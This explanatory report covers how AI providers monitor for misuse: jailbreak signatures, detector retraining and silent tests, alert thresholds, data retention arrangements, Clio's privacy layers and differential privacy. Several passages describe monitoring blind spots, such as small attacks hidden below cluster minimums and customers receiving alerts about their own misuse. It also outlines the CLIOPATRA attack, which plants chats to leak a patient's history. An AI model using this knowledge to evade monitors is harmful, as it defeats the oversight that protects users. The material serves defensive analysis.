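T is the importance of the attack technique, M is the importance of the models it affects, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easy it is to carry out the attack and to build a defence against it. If T is 4, M is 3, S is 2 and E is 5, the priority is 3.3. Analysts review reports that score above a set level. A language model drafts an analysis, which the analysts check and correct.

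The quickest defence is a signature, a rule that matches particular words or patterns in a prompt. An analyst writes it narrowly enough to avoid most harmless text. Signatures work well against attacks that reuse a template, and their effects are easy to predict, but they don't generalise as well as a trained model. Meanwhile, software applies the new attack technique to known harmful requests to produce training examples, so Cisco can retrain the main detector without waiting for enough real attacks.

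Cisco checks a new signature against all the prompts in its database to see which ones it would flag that the previous set of signatures didn't. It then runs the complete filter, including the new signature, on a large set of prompts in a test environment. If the results are acceptable, it releases the signature to customers gradually. Cisco can also run a silent test on live traffic at this point.

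The silent test is standard for a retrained model because retraining can change decisions unrelated to the new attack. The whole process takes days to weeks. The new version runs beside the old one, and staff compare how often each raises an alert, how many known attacks each catches, and how many false alarms each causes. Where Cisco can't see customers' prompts, it tests with invented or previously collected ones. Cisco then moves customers to the new version gradually and keeps the old one unchanged so that it can switch back at once.

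A silent test measures false alarms well. If a new detector raises none on a million harmless sessions, its true false-alarm rate is very probably below three in a million. But the test provides little information about the hit rate, because the attack may not occur while it runs. The operator therefore also needs examples of the attack that the detector wasn't trained on.

Labelling errors can distort either measurement. If 0.1% of the sessions in a "harmless" test set are really attacks, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, twice the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest system refuses. Swanda and colleagues say labelling errors must be rarer than the false alarms the operator is willing to accept. They explain their process in detail but don't report how many attacks it stopped or how long a typical signature took.

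With a specific detector in place, the operator can consider raising the broad threshold again. In the running example, the low threshold catches 33 attacks a day that the high one misses. Suppose 25 of them use the new method, and the specific detector catches 22 of those at the cost of 100 false alarms. The table compares the two options after the second stage has examined all the alerts:

| Setting | Sessions sent to the second stage | Hits left | False alarms left |
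|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | about 50,000 | 88 | 500 |
| High threshold and specific detector | about 1,200 | 78 | 11 |

Raising the threshold reduces the second stage's work by almost 98% but causes the system to miss ten more attacks. If a missed attack costs $50,000 and a false alarm $50, those ten misses cost $500,000, while the reduction in false alarms saves only about $24,000. This operator should keep the low threshold until it has detectors for more of the remaining attacks. If the two stages made all the same mistakes, however, the low threshold would leave about 10,000 false alarms, costing about $500,000 a day, and would have almost no advantage.

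## Keeping usage records without exposing users

To find a pattern across many requests, an operator has to keep some record of the earlier ones. Many business customers sign zero data retention agreements because they want the operator to keep nothing. Under these agreements, the operator's software can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare today's requests with last week's.

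How long an operator keeps records limits how much evidence it can gather. In the earlier odds example, 20 independent, slightly suspicious requests raised the chance that a user was an attacker to 25%. If the user sends one such request every three days, all 20 take about two months. An operator that deletes everything after 30 days never has more than about ten of them, which gives a chance of 0.6%. An operator that keeps nothing has only the current request to judge by, which gives a chance of 0.015%.

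An AI provider could keep a running score for each user and delete the text. Anthropic already stores safety classifier results for customers with zero data retention to enforce its rules. But a score reflects only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. When staff build a detector for a new attack, they can search last month's conversations only if someone has kept the text.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

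In March 2026, Anthropic staff sent the company's leadership a report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. On 9 June the company began requiring that all prompts and answers be stored for 30 days for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The rule also covers later models of similar ability, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, so the change affected only organisations with zero data retention.

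Anthropic's main reason for keeping usage records was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. It was also concerned about stolen access keys. To reassure customers, Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a stored conversation, and reviewers cannot alter the log.

That did not satisfy many banks, law firms and drug companies. They objected to who would do the review, not to the review itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a firm that gives sensitive data to a new company may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Rules also govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. The firms' own staff have the training and clearance to read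 these, but Anthropic's reviewers may not.

### Monitoring data that the customer stores

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already testing it with a few customers. On 20 August, according to the technology site The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that his company was working on automated monitoring of data that customers would store themselves.

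Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September after consulting more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that a public beta opened on 23 November. Until then, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention, accepting for almost three months the monitoring gap that the June rule was meant to close.

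The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Amazon's and Google's platforms | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing storage of its own | In the customer's own cloud account |
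| Who holds the keys | The customer, if eligible and if it chooses to | The customer, for anything on OpenAI's storage | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What looks for misuse | Automated systems | Automated systems | Automated systems, which the cloud provider runs on some platforms |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer receives the full alert; OpenAI receives its category and severity | The customer |
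| Who reads the flagged conversation | A small group of Anthropic's reviewers | The customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it | The customer's security team |

Each alert in Anthropic's system is a "Safety Case". Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a case contains no prompts or answers. The security team can load it into the software it already uses for other alerts, then look up the conversations in its own storage. Abdullahi reports that the team also tells Anthropic what it found.

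A customer that holds the encryption keys controls access to its conversations, but it has to let the monitoring software use the keys, because the software can't analyse text that it can't decrypt. The customer's privacy still depends on what the software does with the text and on who can change the software.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, discusses technical ways to guarantee this. One is confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. Another is remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of which program is running. A customer could check the statement before releasing its key. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are particularly awkward when attacks are emerging, because an operator may want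 to install a new detector within hours, but the customer would have to check each changed program again or trust it without checking.

OpenAI promised to publish a technical paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until then, nobody outside the company could check its central claim. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse and has people review them, because US law requires it to report such images.

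### What Anthropic can read

Press accounts of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards contradict each other. The software company MindStudio warns in *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention* that "Anthropic still reads" the data, while according to a caption in Abdullahi's article, the system works "without reading customer data". Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, presents the change as a complete retreat from data retention.

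According to Anthropic's documents, its software processes the text of conversations over a "rolling window" of traffic and looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or use stolen credentials. Its employees do not need to see the text, because alerts go directly to the customer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists 30-day retention as a condition of using these models, and customers in the new programme meet it by keeping the records themselves.

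"Zero data retention" here therefore means that Anthropic keeps no copy, although one still exists. This helps a bank that must control who sees its records. It matters less to someone who worries that the records exist at all, since a thief or a court could still obtain them from the bank.

Customers can choose separately whether to store data in their own account, use their own keys and have review fully automated. A firm that chose only its own keys, for example, might leave Anthropic's reviewers able to open flagged conversations. Some features also store data outside the arrangement. If an employee uploads a document through Anthropic's separate file service, it stays there until somebody deletes it or it expires, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block such features. Anthropic does refuse new batch jobs, which process many requests together and need 29 days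 of storage.

### When the alert goes to the customer

Sending alerts to the customer works well when an employee or an outsider is misusing the customer's account. For example, a bank's security team knows whether it hired somebody to test the login page, and an AI company's reviewer doesn't, so the team can clear many false alarms in seconds.

The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A company that secretly copied Claude would receive the alerts about its own campaign and could report that nothing was wrong. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the programme to eligible organisations, and it still checks each request separately.

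OpenAI keeps more power to act because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on enforcement. But it has to decide without seeing the conversation, so an innocent customer who wants to appeal may have to choose between losing access and showing OpenAI the text the system was built to protect.

Neither announcement explains whether the software compares one customer's traffic with another's. This could matter a great deal because campaigns like Alibaba's used thousands of accounts. If each customer's records are stored separately, a monitor that examines one customer at a time would miss the links between accounts. Sharing small signals between customers, such as a fingerprint of a repeated instruction, could help detect those links without revealing whole conversations.

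### How Clio protects users

The systems above keep full conversations and restrict who can read them. Anthropic's Clio, the clustering tool, reduces what the analyst sees. It has four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out names and other personal details.
2. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information.
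4. Another model checks the finished descriptions and removes clusters that could still identify somebody.

The second layer has to count accounts because one person can fill a cluster alone. Somebody who has 300 conversations about their divorce would pass a minimum of 100 conversations. Adding a minimum of 50 accounts would remove the cluster unless many other people had asked about similar things.

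Later layers can also remove private information that earlier ones miss. Suppose a summary of one conversation wrongly includes the name of a small town. If the other 999 summaries in the cluster don't mention the town, the model that describes the cluster is unlikely to include it. Tamkin and colleagues checked the layers on a sample of 5,000 conversations and found that private information became rarer as the data passed through them, and almost none was left at the end.

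This is good evidence about ordinary use, where nobody is trying to defeat the protections. Annamalai and colleagues tested a harder case in *CLIOPATRA*, where an attacker plants chats in a chosen cluster. They invented patients who had described their medical problems to a chatbot, and an attacker who knew each patient's basic demographics and one symptom. The attacker wrote many chats resembling the patient's probable chat, and in a large minority of cases the cluster's description then revealed the patient's medical history.

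The attack defeats the minimum cluster size because the attacker's own accounts count toward it. A cluster of 50 accounts doesn't protect a user if the attacker owns the other 49. The model that checks the descriptions also missed serious leaks. It receives only the text, and "men in their forties with asthma and diabetes" looks like a harmless description of a group unless you know, as only the attacker does, that the group contains one real patient.

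The practical danger is smaller than this may suggest, because the attacker has to see the cluster descriptions, which Anthropic mostly uses internally, and the patient's conversation has to be in the sample. But an operator that publishes detailed clusters, or sells reports on how people use its service, should not assume that a minimum cluster size protects its users.

### Differential privacy

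Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. An analyst adds random noise to the calculation, so that the result would be almost equally likely whether or not that person's data was included. Formally, for any set of possible results,

P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person) + δ,

and the same holds with the two reversed. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value protects people better. Delta (δ) is a very small allowance for rare results that reveal more.

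Suppose an acquaintance thinks there is a 10% chance that your conversations are in a set of data. Leaving δ aside, a report with an ε of 1 can raise that to at most about 23%, and one with an ε of 0.1 to at most about 11%. Unlike the protection from Clio's layers, these limits hold whatever else the acquaintance knows, even if they have filled the service with fake chats.

Urania, Google's 2025 system, adds noise when it clusters conversations and again when it counts the keywords in each cluster. Rare words, which are most likely to identify somebody, tend to disappear. A language model then describes each cluster using only the surviving keywords, so it can't repeat other private details from the conversations.

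When the researchers strengthened the privacy guarantee, Urania's descriptions captured less of what was in the conversations. This loss of detail may not matter to readers who want a general picture, and language models acting as judges sometimes preferred Urania's short descriptions to those from a version without the guarantee. It would matter more to an investigator, since "search keywords" is a much less useful lead than "search keywords for mattress shops".

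A simplified calculation shows how noise can hide a small attack. Suppose each account belongs to one cluster. The program adds noise to the number of accounts in each cluster and shows the cluster only if the noisy number exceeds a limit. The limit must be high enough that a cluster with a single account has only a one in a million chance of appearing. With Laplace noise, a standard type, the limit is about 14 accounts when ε is 1 and about 132 when ε is 0.1.

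| Accounts in the cluster | Chance that it appears, ε = 1 | Chance that it appears, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | below 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.8% | below 0.001% |
| 20 | 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| 150 | almost 100% | 92% |

Continuous monitoring makes this harder because each new report reveals a little more about anyone who uses the service every week. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a year of weekly reports with an ε of 1 each would total 52, which is practically no guarantee. Keeping the total at 1 would leave each report an ε of only about 0.02, which would raise the limit to nearly 700 accounts. Better accounting methods reduce the problem but don't remove it.

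### Attacks too small to appear

Any rule that hides small groups to protect the people in them also hides attacks by small groups. If Clio discarded clusters with fewer than 50 accounts, the propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts would never have appeared. If 12 accounts began to use a new jailbreak and the number doubled every week, the cluster would stay hidden for about the first two weeks, when a warning would be most useful.

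Lowering the minimum cluster size helps investigators but also exposes ordinary users. A cluster of 12 accounts might be involved in a new fraud, or might belong to 12 people with the same rare disease. The program can't treat the two cases differently without prior information about which is harmful.

Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes in safety investigations. Authorised staff also need to trace clusters to accounts in these investigations, because they can't identify whom to investigate or ban from a description alone. Differential privacy could not replace these investigations, since it is designed to keep any one person from noticeably affecting the result.

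During a safety investigation, users' privacy depends mainly on rules about who may read conversations, and on whether those people follow them. Clio's summaries still help, because staff can dismiss most harmless clusters without opening a conversation. When a small cluster is growing quickly, an operator could also show staff only that fact and the cluster's general subject until a second person approves opening it. This would slow investigations a little but leave a record of why someone opened the cluster.

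### Each false alarm may open a private conversation

A low alert threshold also reduces users' privacy. If a person reviews every alert on the hypothetical day with a million sessions, strangers read about 49,000 more innocent conversations at the low threshold than at the high one. Some will be about illness, debt or marriage, because the subjects that set off safety detectors are often private.

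An operator can include the harm from reading innocent conversations when calculating the threshold. The extra attacks caught would have cost $1.65 million, so the low threshold is worthwhile only if each extra false alarm costs less than about $34. If the reviewer's time costs $5, the harm from reading one innocent conversation must be below about $29. This harm has no market price, and people would value it very differently for a conversation about a recipe than for one about suicidal thoughts.

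Staged review reduces the harm considerably. In the earlier example, the second model cut the number of false alarms that people had to read from 50,000 to about 500. Software still processes every flagged conversation, but most people would probably object less to that than to a stranger reading it. But if the operator stores every flagged conversation for longer than usual, as Anthropic can under its 30-day rule, a false alarm keeps a private conversation on file longer even when nobody has read it. Once the second model clears a conversation, the operator should therefore restore its normal deletion date.

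When alerts go to the customer, the customer's staff read the false alarms instead of the AI company's. An employee who has asked a work assistant about sick leave or a dispute with a manager might prefer to have a stranger at an AI company read the conversation than the employer's security team. The employer may have had the right to read it anyway, but an alert gives it a reason to look. The customer also pays for the reviewers, so the company that sets the threshold no longer bears the main cost of setting it too low. That company learns how many alerts were false only if customers report back.
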